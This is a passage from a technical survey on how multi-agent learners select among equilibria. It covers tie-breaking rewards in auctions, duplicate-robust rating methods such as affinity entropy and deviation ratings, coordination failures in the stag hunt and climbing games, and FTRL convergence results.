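In many games, the altered game's equilibrium is also an exact equilibrium of the original. This holds if the equilibrium is pure and, whenever two pure policies earn an agent different amounts in the original game against pure opponents, those amounts differ by more than h. Any profitable switch would then gain more than h, which the bound rules out. In the auction, all prices and values are multiples of 10 and h is only 0.3, so every pure equilibrium of the altered game is also an equilibrium of the original.

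A mixed equilibrium has no such protection, because the secondary reward shifts the probabilities that keep the agents indifferent. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, if the player who wants to match gets a bonus of 0.1 for playing heads, the opponent plays heads with probability 0.475 instead of 0.5 in the new equilibrium. In the original game, the player who wants to match could gain 0.05 against this opponent by always playing tails.

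The bound favours small rewards, but a reward can be too small to work. An agent trained with an entropy bonus of weight τ tends to choose each action with probability proportional to e<sup>v/τ</sup>, where v is the action's value (economists call this logit choice). With τ = 0.01, the fee of 0.1 makes the weak bidder about 22,000 times as likely to drop at 30 as to stay. With τ = 0.1, it drops there only 73% of the time. Trembles can also outweigh the fee. If the strong bidder drops by mistake in 1% of rounds, staying at 10 earns the weak bidder 0.3 on average, so a fee below 0.3 no longer makes it leave at once.

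After training, the programmer should freeze the policies, remove the secondary reward and compute each agent's best response in the original game. Removing the reward restores the tie, so the policies may drift if training continues. Computing NashConv in both the altered and original games helps to locate any problem. If it is zero in the altered game and positive in the original, the secondary reward is too large. If it is positive in both, the agents have probably not finished learning. d'Eon and colleagues removed their penalties in this way and reported NashConv only for the original game.

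A large penalty can create equilibria that make no sense in the original game. d'Eon and colleagues once tried limiting the length of their auctions by giving all bidders a negative payoff if bidding reached the limit. Weak bidders who would otherwise have won nothing could then threaten to bid up to the limit, and stronger bidders conceded a licence to avoid the penalty.

### The tie-break is an assumption about behaviour

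The fee made the weak bidder leave at once. Suppose the programmer instead pays the weak bidder 1% of whatever the strong bidder pays, a mild form of spite. The weak bidder then earns 0.1 if it drops out at 10 and 0.4 if it holds out to 40, so it holds out and the seller receives 40. Like the fee, this secondary reward is far too small to upset a pure equilibrium. Both results are equilibria of the original game, so NashConv does not distinguish between them.

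| Secondary reward | The weak bidder drops at | Revenue | NashConv in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 0.1 for each price at which it stays | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1% of the price the strong bidder pays | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Choosing a tie-breaking rule means making an assumption about real bidders. A company that pays a team of advisers for every day of bidding may prefer to leave early. One that will compete with the winner for customers may want the winner to overpay. d'Eon and colleagues chose penalties that favour straightforward bids and short auctions. They suggest that future work should also try spiteful bidders, to see how far the findings depend on the bidder model. Small random rewards would also break almost every tie, but the result would be as arbitrary as before.

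An analyst who has evidence about the bidders, for instance from earlier auctions, can justify choosing one tie-break. Otherwise, the analyst can only forecast a revenue between 10 and 40. In a larger auction, the analyst can look for the lowest and highest revenue by giving bidders a tiny share of the seller's revenue in one set of training runs and charging them the same share in another. The true range may be wider, since training can miss equilibria. Averaging the runs instead would give more weight to equilibria that turn up more often, which d'Eon and colleagues advise against because the choice of algorithm affects which ones training finds.

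### Choosing an equilibrium without counting duplicates

An analyst who knows all the payoffs of a game can compute an equilibrium directly instead of waiting to see where training ends. One well-known method uses logit choice. At a very high τ, payoffs hardly matter and every agent plays all its actions with nearly equal probability. As τ falls, the agents respond more sharply to payoffs. The method follows their policies from these nearly equal probabilities down to τ = 0 and selects the equilibrium they reach.

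If two actions A and B have the same value, logit choice gives each a probability of 1/2. If B is listed twice, each of the three entries gets 1/3, and B's total rises to 2/3. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that with b entries for B, a uniform distribution over the entries gives B a total probability of b/(1 + b). They point out that the duplicates move the method's starting point, so it may reach a different equilibrium.

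In a variant of the coordination game, matching on A gives each agent a payoff of 10 and matching on B gives 8. Both agents start by playing each listed action equally often. If A and B are each listed once, A is worth 5 on average and B is worth 4, so both agents shift towards A and the method selects A. If B is listed twice for both agents, they start by playing A one third of the time. A is then worth 3.33 and B is worth 5.33, so the method selects B and each agent gets 8 instead of 10.

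Another common rule, choosing the equilibrium with the highest entropy, has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues show this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −12 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The game has two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and a mixed one, in which each swerves with probability 11/12. The rule selects the mixed equilibrium because its entropy, added over both drivers, is 0.83 bits, while the pure equilibria have zero entropy.

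If each driver has two identical "straight" actions, the pure equilibria have higher entropy than the mixed one. In a pure equilibrium, the driver who goes straight can toss a coin between the two actions, which raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit. In the mixed equilibrium the drivers rarely go straight, so the copy raises the entropy only to 0.99 bits. The rule now selects equilibria in which one driver always gives way, but it does not determine which one. The gap grows with more copies. With three "straight" actions each, the entropy is 1.58 bits in the pure equilibria and 1.09 bits in the mixed one. Earlier research had shown that copies do not affect which equilibrium the maximum-entropy rule selects in two-player zero-sum games, but this example shows that the result does not carry over to other games.

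Equivalent actions cause problems for other tools too. Researchers sometimes split a game into a part in which the agents' incentives line up with one shared score and a part in which the agents chase each other in cycles. Matching pennies is purely cyclic, but *Decomposition of Games* (2019) shows that duplicating one of its actions gives a quite different split, although the game is strategically the same.

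Liu and colleagues' repair is a measure called affinity entropy, which treats a group of copies as one action. For exact copies it reduces to

H = (1/p) [1 − Σ<sub>c</sub> m<sub>c</sub><sup>p+1</sup>],

where m<sub>c</sub> is the total probability of group c and p is a parameter between 0 and 1. With p = 1, A in one group and both copies of B in the other, this is 1 − m<sub>A</sub>² − m<sub>B</sub>², which is highest when each group has probability 1/2. It makes no difference how an agent divides B's half between the copies. If the logit method starts from this point instead of an even spread over the list, the coordination game leads to A again, however many times B appears. In chicken, the repaired method goes on selecting the mixed equilibrium after the copying.

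The repair was tested on a ranking of 17 language models over 500 prompts, treated as a game between two players that choose models and one that chooses prompts. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, adding 250 copies of prompts on which the top model did badly was enough to push it well down the ranking. The equilibrium ratings did not change even with 500 copies. When ordinary entropy was put back into the same procedure, the ratings were no longer stable. The guarantee does not cover prompts that are only nearly identical, but the rankings changed gradually when these were added.

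The method measures how similar two actions are by comparing the acting agent's own payoffs from each, averaged over random play by the others. It therefore cannot distinguish a harmless duplicate from an unconditional tie that affects another agent's payoffs. In the game above with only Top available, Left and Right always give the column agent 2, so affinity entropy treats them as copies. Its value is then the same however the column agent divides its probability between them, although the row agent gets 3 from one and 2 from the other. Including every agent's payoffs in the comparison would fix this.

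### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose an equilibrium by rating the actions instead. Their method uses coarse correlated equilibria. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution σ over combinations of actions, which lets the agents coordinate as if they all followed a shared signal. The condition is that no agent would gain on average by ignoring the signal and always playing one fixed action. The gain to agent i from always playing a′ is

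δ<sub>i</sub>(a′) = Σ<sub>a</sub> σ(a) [u<sub>i</sub>(a′, a<sub>−i</sub>) − u<sub>i</sub>(a)].

The method first chooses σ to minimise the largest of these gains over all agents and actions. It fixes the gains that cannot go any lower, then minimises the largest remaining gain, and repeats this until it has fixed them all. The final gains are the ratings. They are never above zero, and a strongly negative rating means an agent would lose a lot by always playing that action. Each step is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly, and the number of steps is at most the total number of actions.

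Marris and colleagues prove that every finite game has exactly one set of ratings, and that an action that is always at least as good as another never gets a lower rating. An exact copy of an action gets the same rating as the original and leaves all other ratings unchanged, because it repeats a condition that σ already had to meet and adds no new possible set of gains. This proof requires the copy to be identical for every agent, as in the reduced form.

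One of their examples is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. They rated large populations of mixed policies for this game. Ranking policies by average payoff put rock first in an evenly spread population and scissors first when most policies were close to paper. Deviation ratings were equal for all policies in both cases. In another experiment, they started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both kinds of rating moved the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum poker game, but only deviation ratings did so in a negotiation game that was not zero-sum.

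The ratings are unique, but the distribution σ they are calculated from may not be, and it need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game with a payoff of 10 for A and 8 for B, the method has both agents play A with probability 4/9 and both play B with probability 5/9. A and B then get the same rating, −4.44, so the ratings do not favour the convention with the higher payoff. Agents would also need a shared signal to follow σ.

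The ratings also do not break harmful ties. All four of the weak bidder's exit prices get a rating of zero, so forecasting the seller's revenue still requires adding a secondary reward or reporting a range.

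## Which equilibrium independent learners reach

Learning agents follow their rewards from wherever they start rather than applying a rule to select an equilibrium. If failed coordination is heavily penalized, this often leads them to a safe equilibrium with lower rewards than another one in the same game.

### Basins of attraction

The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone:

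| | Agent 2 hunts stag | Agent 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If agent 2 hunts stag with probability q, hunting stag gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 4q, while hunting hare always gives 3. Stag is therefore better only if q is above 3/4. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are strict equilibria. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4, but after a small deviation in either direction, learners move further away from it.

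The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Let p and q be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt stag. Under policy gradient, p changes in proportion to 4q − 3 and q in proportion to 4p − 3, so their sum changes in proportion to 4(p + q) − 6. The sum grows if it starts above 3/2 and shrinks if it starts below, while the gap between p and q closes. The stag basin is therefore the corner where p + q exceeds 3/2, which is one eighth of all starting points. An agent that starts at 0.65 still learns to hunt stag if its partner starts at 0.9. Untrained agents both start near one half, so they learn to hunt hare.

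One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every agent earns more in it, as both hunters do with stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one when an agent does not know which equilibrium its partner will follow. Harsanyi and Selten compare two equilibria of a two-agent game by multiplying what each agent would lose by deviating alone. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 3 × 3 = 9 for hare, so hare risk-dominates because its product is larger. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who chooses each action with equal probability.

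The two criteria often agree. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which both agents get 3 if they match on one action, 1 if they match on the other and 0 if they choose different actions. The better action has the higher expected payoff when the partner picks it more than a quarter of the time. Two agents that each expect the other to pick it 49% of the time therefore choose it from the first step and never switch.

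### The climbing and penalty games

In the stag hunt, a hare hunter loses nothing when its partner goes after the stag alone. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced two games showing that agents with identical interests do not necessarily do better. Researchers still test new algorithms on these games. Both agents receive the payoff in the cell.

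| Climbing game | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

| Penalty game (k is zero or negative) | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

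The climbing game has two pure equilibria, (a, a) worth 11 and (b, b) worth 7. Early in training the partner is still exploring, so each agent learns an action's average payoff over the partner's random choices. These averages are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c for agent 1, and −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67 for agent 2. Both agents therefore turn to c, although (c, c) is not an equilibrium.

Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners followed this path and then continued to (b, b). Once agent 2 mostly played c, agent 1 found that b gave 6 instead of 5 and switched. Agent 2 then found that b gave 7 instead of 6 and switched too. They stayed there because an agent that tries a alone gets −30.

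Action c keeps the agents from reaching the payoff of 11, even though neither agent plays it in the end. Without c, an agent would do better choosing a whenever its partner picks a more than 47% of the time, so two agents starting from an even split between a and b would go straight to the payoff of 11.

In the penalty game, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 against a random partner and b averages 2/3, so b looks best once k falls below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that agents reached one of the good equilibria less often as the penalty grew. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, tuned how fast exploration faded and got ordinary Q-learners to a good equilibrium in 97% of trials with a penalty of −100, which Claus and Boutilier had thought would make the safe outcome virtually certain. They warn that changing one setting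 of the exploration schedule can make the learners fail, and their best schedule for the climbing game succeeded in only 16% of trials.

Letting agents observe each other's actions did not help much. Claus and Boutilier's "joint-action learners" knew the reward for every combination of actions, but they still judged each action by its average reward against the partner's past behaviour. Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium if the learning rate falls suitably, agents keep trying every action and the probability of exploring goes to zero, but these conditions do not favour the better equilibrium.

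The problem persists with deep learning. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) reduced the penalties in several cooperative games, including these two, because under the original penalties the expected policy gradient in most of them points away from the best outcome at the start of training. More data makes the estimate of that gradient more accurate but doesn't change the gradient's direction. *QSIM* (2026) uses a rearranged climbing game and notes that many algorithms still get stuck at its safer equilibria.

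### What stops learners from coordinating

Matignon and colleagues list five obstacles for independent learners with a common payoff:

- **Pareto-selection.** Several equilibria are equally good but do not mix. In the penalty game, an agent playing a and a partner playing c are each following a best equilibrium, and together they get k.
- **Non-stationarity.** Old experience becomes misleading as the other agents learn.
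- **Stochasticity.** When payoffs are random, an agent cannot easily tell bad luck from a change in its partner's behaviour.
- **Alter-exploration.** Other agents' experiments disturb what an agent learns. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. At ε = 0.1 this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.
- **Shadowed equilibria.** A joint action shadows an equilibrium if deviating alone from the equilibrium can be worse than any lone deviation from the joint action. In the climbing game (c, c) shadows both equilibria, since the worst lone deviation gives 0 from (c, c) and −30 from either of them.

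The last two make each other worse, because shadowing only matters while an agent is deviating. Many researchers call the result relative overgeneralisation, in which agents prefer actions that do tolerably with many partner actions over one that does very well with the right partner action. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) picture a landscape with a low, wide peak and a high, narrow one, where averaging over a partner's varied choices favours the wide peak. They note that this shifts the search from optimality towards robustness, which is what the user wants in some problems.

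### Optimism, hysteresis and leniency

The usual remedies give less weight to low rewards, on the assumption that most of them come from a partner's exploration and will stop when the partner stops exploring.

Distributed Q-learning is the most extreme of these methods. An agent raises its estimate for an action when a reward is higher and ignores lower rewards, so each estimate becomes the best result the action has given. The agent also keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is strictly higher, which deals with Pareto-selection. The method provably finds the best joint policy when payoffs and transitions are deterministic.

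Hysteretic Q-learning uses two learning rates, a larger one for increases and a smaller one for decreases. Suppose decreases count one tenth as much and the partner still plays at random. Agent 1's estimate for a in the climbing game then settles around the value Q at which the upward and downward pulls cancel:

11 − Q = 0.1 × [(Q + 30) + (Q − 0)], which gives Q = 6.67.

The same calculation gives 4.76 for b and 4.17 for c, so a now looks best to agent 1, and also to agent 2. Both agents prefer a whenever decreases count less than one seventh as much as increases.

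A lenient learner keeps a "temperature" for each action, which falls every time it picks that action. It ignores most of the action's low rewards while the temperature is high and counts nearly all of them once it is low. This helps when payoffs are random. In one version of the climbing game, (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal chance. The average is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best result prefers (b, b) to (a, a), which pays 11. A lenient learner makes the same mistake at first, but as it keeps picking b it starts to count the zeros. Its estimate for b then falls towards 7, and it goes back to a, for which it is still lenient.

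Matignon and colleagues ran 500 trials of each method with the best exploration schedule they could find. The table shows the share of trials that ended at a best joint action. Recursive FMQ, their own method, mixes an action's average reward with its highest reward, according to how often the highest reward occurs.

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Climbing, (b, b) random | Climbing, all payoffs random |
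|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 97% | 16% | not tested | not tested |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 7% | not tested |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Recursive FMQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

They left leniency out because they found it too hard to tune. Panait and colleagues, who developed it, report that lenient agents found the best joint action in about 99% of runs of the ordinary climbing game and 94% of runs of the version in which all payoffs are random. Panait and colleagues chose the settings after trying several on these games, so the settings may need retuning for a new game.

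*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives optimism a mathematical basis. The agent replaces the average reward with (1/κ) log E[e<sup>κr</sup>], where r is the reward, E is the average over the partner's choices and κ sets how much risk the agent seeks. This value approaches the average reward as κ approaches 0 and the maximum reward as κ grows. With κ = 0.3 and a random partner, agent 1 in the climbing game values a at 7.5 and c at 2.6. In a small grid world where the best equilibrium is risky and a worse one is safe, ordinary learners concentrated on the safe equilibrium and optimistic learners on the best one. On a task where two agents balance a ball, optimistic learners had an average return of 169.2, only slightly above the 167.1 of ordinary Q-learning, whose results varied by about 4 between runs.

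*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism only to guide the agents' exploration, through separate networks that track only the highest returns.

### When mistakes never stop

The discussion so far assumes that exploration fades out. If agents instead keep making occasional mistakes, they never settle permanently, because some run of mistakes will eventually move them from any equilibrium to any other. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time agents spend there does not vanish as mistakes become rarer. Usually only the equilibrium that is hardest to leave is stochastically stable.

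Log-linear learning makes this easy to calculate. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action while the others keep theirs. It picks each action with probability proportional to e<sup>v/τ</sup> (logit choice), where v is the action's payoff against the others' current actions. The probability of a mistake that lowers its payoff by d is then roughly e<sup>−d/τ</sup>. In the stag hunt, a hunter who switches from stag to hare loses 1, and its partner's best reply is to switch too. To leave the hare equilibrium, a hunter must make a mistake that loses 3. The agents therefore spend e<sup>2/τ</sup> times as long at hare as at stag, and this ratio grows without limit as τ falls toward 0.

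Garrido-Merchán analyses a milder stag hunt in which a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0. At τ = 2, both agents hunt stag 26% of the time and both hunt hare 43% of the time. At τ = 0.5, they both hunt stag 12% of the time and hare 85% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 they both hunt hare 99.995% of the time. They settle on the hare equilibrium, worth 3, instead of the stag equilibrium, worth 4, and he stresses that more samples or a larger network will not change this.

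His conclusion that exploring learners choose safety over payoff does not hold for every game or every learning rule. When all agents share one payoff, log-linear learning selects the best joint action in the long run. In the climbing game, the easiest way out of (b, b) is for agent 2 to slip to c, which gives up a payoff of 1, and for agent 1 then to try a, which gives up 6. Agent 2's best reply is then a. The total loss is 7, compared with 11 for leaving (a, a). Q-learners fail here because they judge a by its average payoff over the partner's exploration, whereas a log-linear learner responds to the partner's current action. However, log-linear learning can take a long time to reach the best joint action. At τ = 0.5, escaping (b, b) takes on the order of e<sup>14</sup> updates, or about a million.

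The result also changes if agents explore less when they earn more. Wang and Wu analyse agents that test their beliefs about the others against what they observe and replace beliefs that fail. Agents also occasionally replace a belief that passes, but less often the more they earn. The lowest earner is then the most likely to upset an equilibrium, so the process favours approximate equilibria in which the lowest payoff is as high as possible. In the stag hunt, this is the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag. Among competing firms, it can be collusion.

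Most of these results concern games with a single decision. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends them to games with several stages. In its algorithm, a critic estimates the total future payoff of every joint action in every situation, and an actor treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game and applies a known selection rule to that game. The proof works backwards from the last stage, where payoffs are fixed and the rule therefore behaves as it would in a one-shot game. Once play in that stage has settled, the estimates for the stage before it settle too, and so on back to the start.

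The experiments used a two-stage stag hunt, with 100 runs of 10,000 updates for each learning rule. Two hunters who both pursue the stag in both stages get 3.75 each. A hare is worth 2 in a single stage, shared if both pursue it. With log-linear learning, the agents came to hunt hare. They came to hunt stag under a second rule, in which a "content" agent nearly always repeats its last action, and an agent whose situation has changed is more likely to become content again the more it earns. The proofs describe only the long run and give no rate of convergence. The agents must also observe one another's actions and store a value for every joint action, so they are no longer independent learners.

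### Taking the partner's learning into account

Ordinary policy gradient treats the partner as fixed during each update, although the partner is about to update too. Shcherbinin and colleagues studied Meta-MAPG, a 2021 algorithm that accounts for several future updates. It adds two corrections to the usual gradient, one for how an agent's policy affects its own later learning and one for how that policy affects its peers' learning.

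In the stag hunt, the peer correction with one step of look-ahead enlarges the stag basin. Agent 1's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), which rises by 4p per unit of q. Agent 2 will next change q by α(4p − 3), where α is the learning rate, so raising p by one unit raises the next q by 4α. The correction to agent 1's slope is the product of these two rates, 16αp, which always points towards stag. If the programmer scales the correction to equal p, the edge of the stag basin moves from p + q = 3/2 to p + q = 6/5, and the basin grows from 12.5% to 32% of starting points.

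Shcherbinin and colleagues prove that if a small correction pulls policies towards a target equilibrium when they are near it, the correction enlarges the region of guaranteed convergence around that equilibrium. Not every game satisfies this condition. In chicken, a driver who goes straight more often teaches the other to swerve, which is what the first driver wants. The correction therefore pushes both drivers towards going straight and crashing.

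In their own stag hunt, the full method raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. Of the 441 starting points on their grid, 72 switched to cooperation and none switched away from it. The peer correction alone produced the whole gain, and the own-learning correction had no effect when used alone. Taking larger steps with the ordinary gradient did not reproduce the gain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent gains in the short run by defecting, the share of runs that ended in cooperation rose from 8% to 37%.

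The peer correction does not disappear at an equilibrium, so leaving it on can hold the agents slightly away from one. The method therefore fades it out after a warm-up, which guarantees convergence if the agents are already close enough to the target. In the stag hunt, fading it out made no visible difference to the success rate.

The gains have not carried over to neural networks. In the cooking game Overcooked, every method had a median score of zero over 25 runs. The peer correction had the highest average only because a single run scored 117, and none of the 25 runs in which the correction faded out succeeded. The theory also requires the user to choose which equilibrium to aim for.

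### Why brittle equilibria still appear

Lasting exploration tends to favour safe equilibria, but most training runs do not explore for ever. They can therefore settle on brittle equilibria, such as those of the Hanabi agents that failed with unfamiliar partners. A stag hunter does well as long as its partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. Early exploration usually breaks this condition, but once exploration has faded, any pair that happens to be hunting stag will continue. The chance of leaving then shrinks towards zero, and nothing in training tests whether the equilibrium would survive a partner who errs more often.

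A long shared history has a similar effect even if some exploration remains. Each agent has adapted to one partner's habits and seen little else. Claus and Boutilier observed that beliefs built on a lot of experience take a lot of contrary experience to overturn, so an agent that meets a new partner may keep following the old convention for a long time.

Optimistic learning methods make brittle equilibria more likely because they discount the penalties that would otherwise steer agents away from them. In the penalty game with k = −10, Panait and colleagues' lenient learners reached a best equilibrium in every run, about half the time at (a, a) and half at (c, c). If agents from different runs were paired, about half the pairs would match and earn 10 while the rest would get −10, for an average of about 0. Agents that had settled on the worse action b would earn 2 with any partner that had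 also settled on b. Optimism therefore suits a team that will stay together but can harm agents that will have to work with partners they didn't train with.

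## When to restrict attention to pure equilibria

Researchers can narrow the choice of equilibria by ignoring the mixed ones. d'Eon and colleagues suggest considering this for auction studies, and they found a pure equilibrium in the vast majority of their games. Pure equilibria are easier to find and check, and several theorems show that many learning methods are unlikely to settle anywhere else. But some games have no pure equilibrium, and in others randomising is part of playing well.

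### Fewer candidates and cheaper checks

A finite game has a finite number of pure combinations, so a computer can test whether each one is an equilibrium. Three agents with five actions each have 125 combinations, and each test takes 12 comparisons because each agent has four alternative actions. Mixed policies form a continuum, so they can't be listed and tested one by one.

A long game has too many pure policies to list, but checking a single learned result still takes much less computation if it is pure. To find an agent's best response, the programmer has to follow every reply the opponents might make. A pure opponent makes one reply to each sequence of the agent's moves, while an opponent that mixes five actions in each of ten rounds can reply in up to 5<sup>10</sup> ways, or nearly ten million. Computing NashConv exactly may therefore be feasible only for pure policies.

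### Follow the regularised leader

Most of the theory concerns a family of learning methods known as follow the regularised leader (FTRL). Each agent keeps a score y(a) for every action a and repeats two steps:

1. It works out what each action would have earned against the others' current policies and adds this to the action's score, multiplied by a learning rate γ: y(a) ← y(a) + γu<sub>i</sub>(a, π<sub>−i</sub>).
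2. It chooses the probabilities x(a) that maximise Σ<sub>a</sub> x(a)y(a) − h(x).

The "leader" is the action with the highest score, and without h the agent would always play it. The regulariser h is a penalty that is lowest when the probabilities are equal, so the agent moves towards the leader gradually. With h = Σ<sub>a</sub> x(a) log x(a), each probability is proportional to e<sup>y(a)</sup>. This is multiplicative weights, the method Kolumbus and Nisan gave their bidders. With h = ½Σ<sub>a</sub> x(a)², the agent picks the probabilities closest to its scores. For two actions A and B, x(A) = ½ + ½[y(A) − y(B)], cut off at 0 and 1.

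Suppose an agent in the coordination game has a partner who keeps playing A 60% of the time. A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so with γ = 0.1 the gap between their scores grows by 0.2 per round. After five rounds, an agent using multiplicative weights plays A 73% of the time, and it will approach 100% without reaching it. An agent using the quadratic penalty plays A every time by then.

### Why only strict equilibria attract learners

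An equilibrium is stable if agents that start close to it stay close, and attracting if agents that start close enough converge to it. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria* that only strict equilibria can be both under follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) learning. Their proof treats learning as a continuous process with exact payoffs. Earlier research had proved the converse, that every strict equilibrium is stable and attracting.

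Matching pennies shows why mixed equilibria fail. The first player wins if the coins match, and the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser −1. Let p and q be the first and second players' probabilities of choosing heads. Let z<sub>1</sub> be the first player's score for heads minus its score for tails, and z<sub>2</sub> the same for the second. Then z<sub>1</sub> changes at a rate of 4q − 2 and z<sub>2</sub> at a rate of 2 − 4p. Neither rate depends on that player's own score.

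We can plot a small cloud of starting points with z<sub>1</sub> on the horizontal axis and z<sub>2</sub> on the vertical. All points at the same height move sideways at the same speed, so the sideways motion slides the layers of the cloud past one another, like cards in a deck. The vertical motion does the same to its columns. Sliding changes the cloud's shape but not its area, so the cloud cannot shrink to the point (0, 0), where both players toss fair coins. Instead, the players circle this point forever. If they learn in separate steps rather than continuously, they spiral away from it.

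Flokas and colleagues show that FTRL preserves volume in this way in every finite game, because an action's payoff depends on what the other agents do and not on how often the agent itself plays it. The argument doesn't apply to strict equilibria, because they lie infinitely far away on the graph. As two agents learn to play A in the coordination game, A's lead over B grows without limit. The cloud moves towards infinity and keeps its area, while the probabilities of playing A all approach 1.

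If only some agents randomise, the proof removes every action with zero probability in the equilibrium. The equilibrium is fully mixed in the smaller game that remains, so the first argument applies.

*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extended the result to learning in separate steps with incomplete information. In the hardest case, each agent sees only the payoff of the action it took. It estimates that action's payoff by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of taking the action, and it estimates the payoffs of its other actions as zero. These estimates are right on average but very noisy for rare actions, so the agent also explores at random. The proof requires the learning rate and the exploration rate to fall at suitable speeds over n rounds, for instance slightly faster than n<sup>−2/3</sup> and n<sup>−1/3</sup> respectively.

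The answer is the same when agents have less information. In almost all games, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with a probability as close to 1 as desired if and only if it is strict. Giannou and colleagues needed a different proof, because random jumps do not preserve volume. The actions that an agent mixes in equilibrium are equally good on average, but in a single round one often does better than another. The agent then shifts towards the better action, which can carry its policy out of any sufficiently small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

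These theorems don't establish which strict equilibrium the agents will reach, or whether they will reach one from a distant starting point. They also concern the agents' policies at a given moment, not their averages over time. In matching pennies, the average policy still approaches a fair coin over a long run, and this kind of average convergence is why CFR can solve poker. Averages are a poor guide in other games. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) describes a two-player game in which both agents have negative regret even though every action they play is strictly worse than some other action, whatever the opponent does.

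### What ties do to the guarantee

An equilibrium, even a pure one, is not strict if some agent has an aliased best response. All four endings of the four-price auction are equilibria of this kind, so the theorems don't guarantee convergence to any of them. If both bidders use multiplicative weights, the strong bidder's mistakes die out so quickly that the weak bidder's probabilities settle at values that depend on where they started.

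Flokas et al. and Giannou et al. exclude this case by assuming that agents in equilibrium play every best response with positive probability. This is true in almost all games if the payoffs are arbitrary numbers. Auctions often violate this condition, just as they fall outside Govindan and Wilson's proof.

Boone and Mertikopoulos cover games with ties by looking at sets of actions instead of single equilibria. A set consists of one subset of actions for each agent. It is closed under better replies if, as long as the others keep to their subsets, any action outside an agent's subset earns it less than every action inside. They prove that, among sets of this form, exactly those closed under better replies are stable and attracting under a broad class of FTRL methods. Agents approach such a set exponentially fast with multiplicative weights and a constant learning rate, and reach it in a finite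 number of steps with the quadratic penalty.

Every game has at least one minimal set of this kind, meaning a set that contains no smaller one. A minimal set with a single action for each agent is a strict equilibrium. In the game that Kohlberg and Mertens discuss, the minimal set contains Top for the row agent and both Left and Right for the column agent, because those two actions are tied. Learners that start close enough to this set will therefore converge to Top, but the row agent's payoff could end up anywhere between 2 and 3.

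The only such set in the four-price auction is the entire game. If the weak bidder drops at 10, the strong bidder earns 90 whether it planned to stay at every price or to drop at 20, so the set must include both plans. The weak bidder profits from staying against a strong bidder who drops at 20, and if the weak bidder stays, the strong bidder does no worse by dropping at 10. Each tie adds more plans until the set includes all of them.

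A secondary reward does not fix this by itself. The fee of 0.1 gives the weak bidder a reason to drop at 10, but the strong bidder's plans for higher prices still do not affect its own payoff, so the equilibrium is not strict. The revenue can still be predictable. If the agents start close to the equilibrium, the weak bidder learns to drop at 10 and the strong bidder's unused plans stop changing. Long games usually have ties like this in situations that never arise, so a lack of strictness matters only if the tied actions can change the outcome.

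### Learning from noisy payoffs

Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, added persistent random shocks to the payoffs in continuous-time FTRL. In any game and at any noise level, every agent then comes arbitrarily close to a pure policy in finite time. It need not stay there, but if all the agents' policies converge, they converge to a pure equilibrium, so they never converge in a game without one. In matching pennies, the shocks make the players drift away from the mixed equilibrium on average, instead of circling it at a fixed distance.

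Cauvin and colleagues also found a technical gap in the part of Boone and Mertikopoulos's proof about starting points near the set. They give their own proof of the same equivalence for continuous time, with or without noise.

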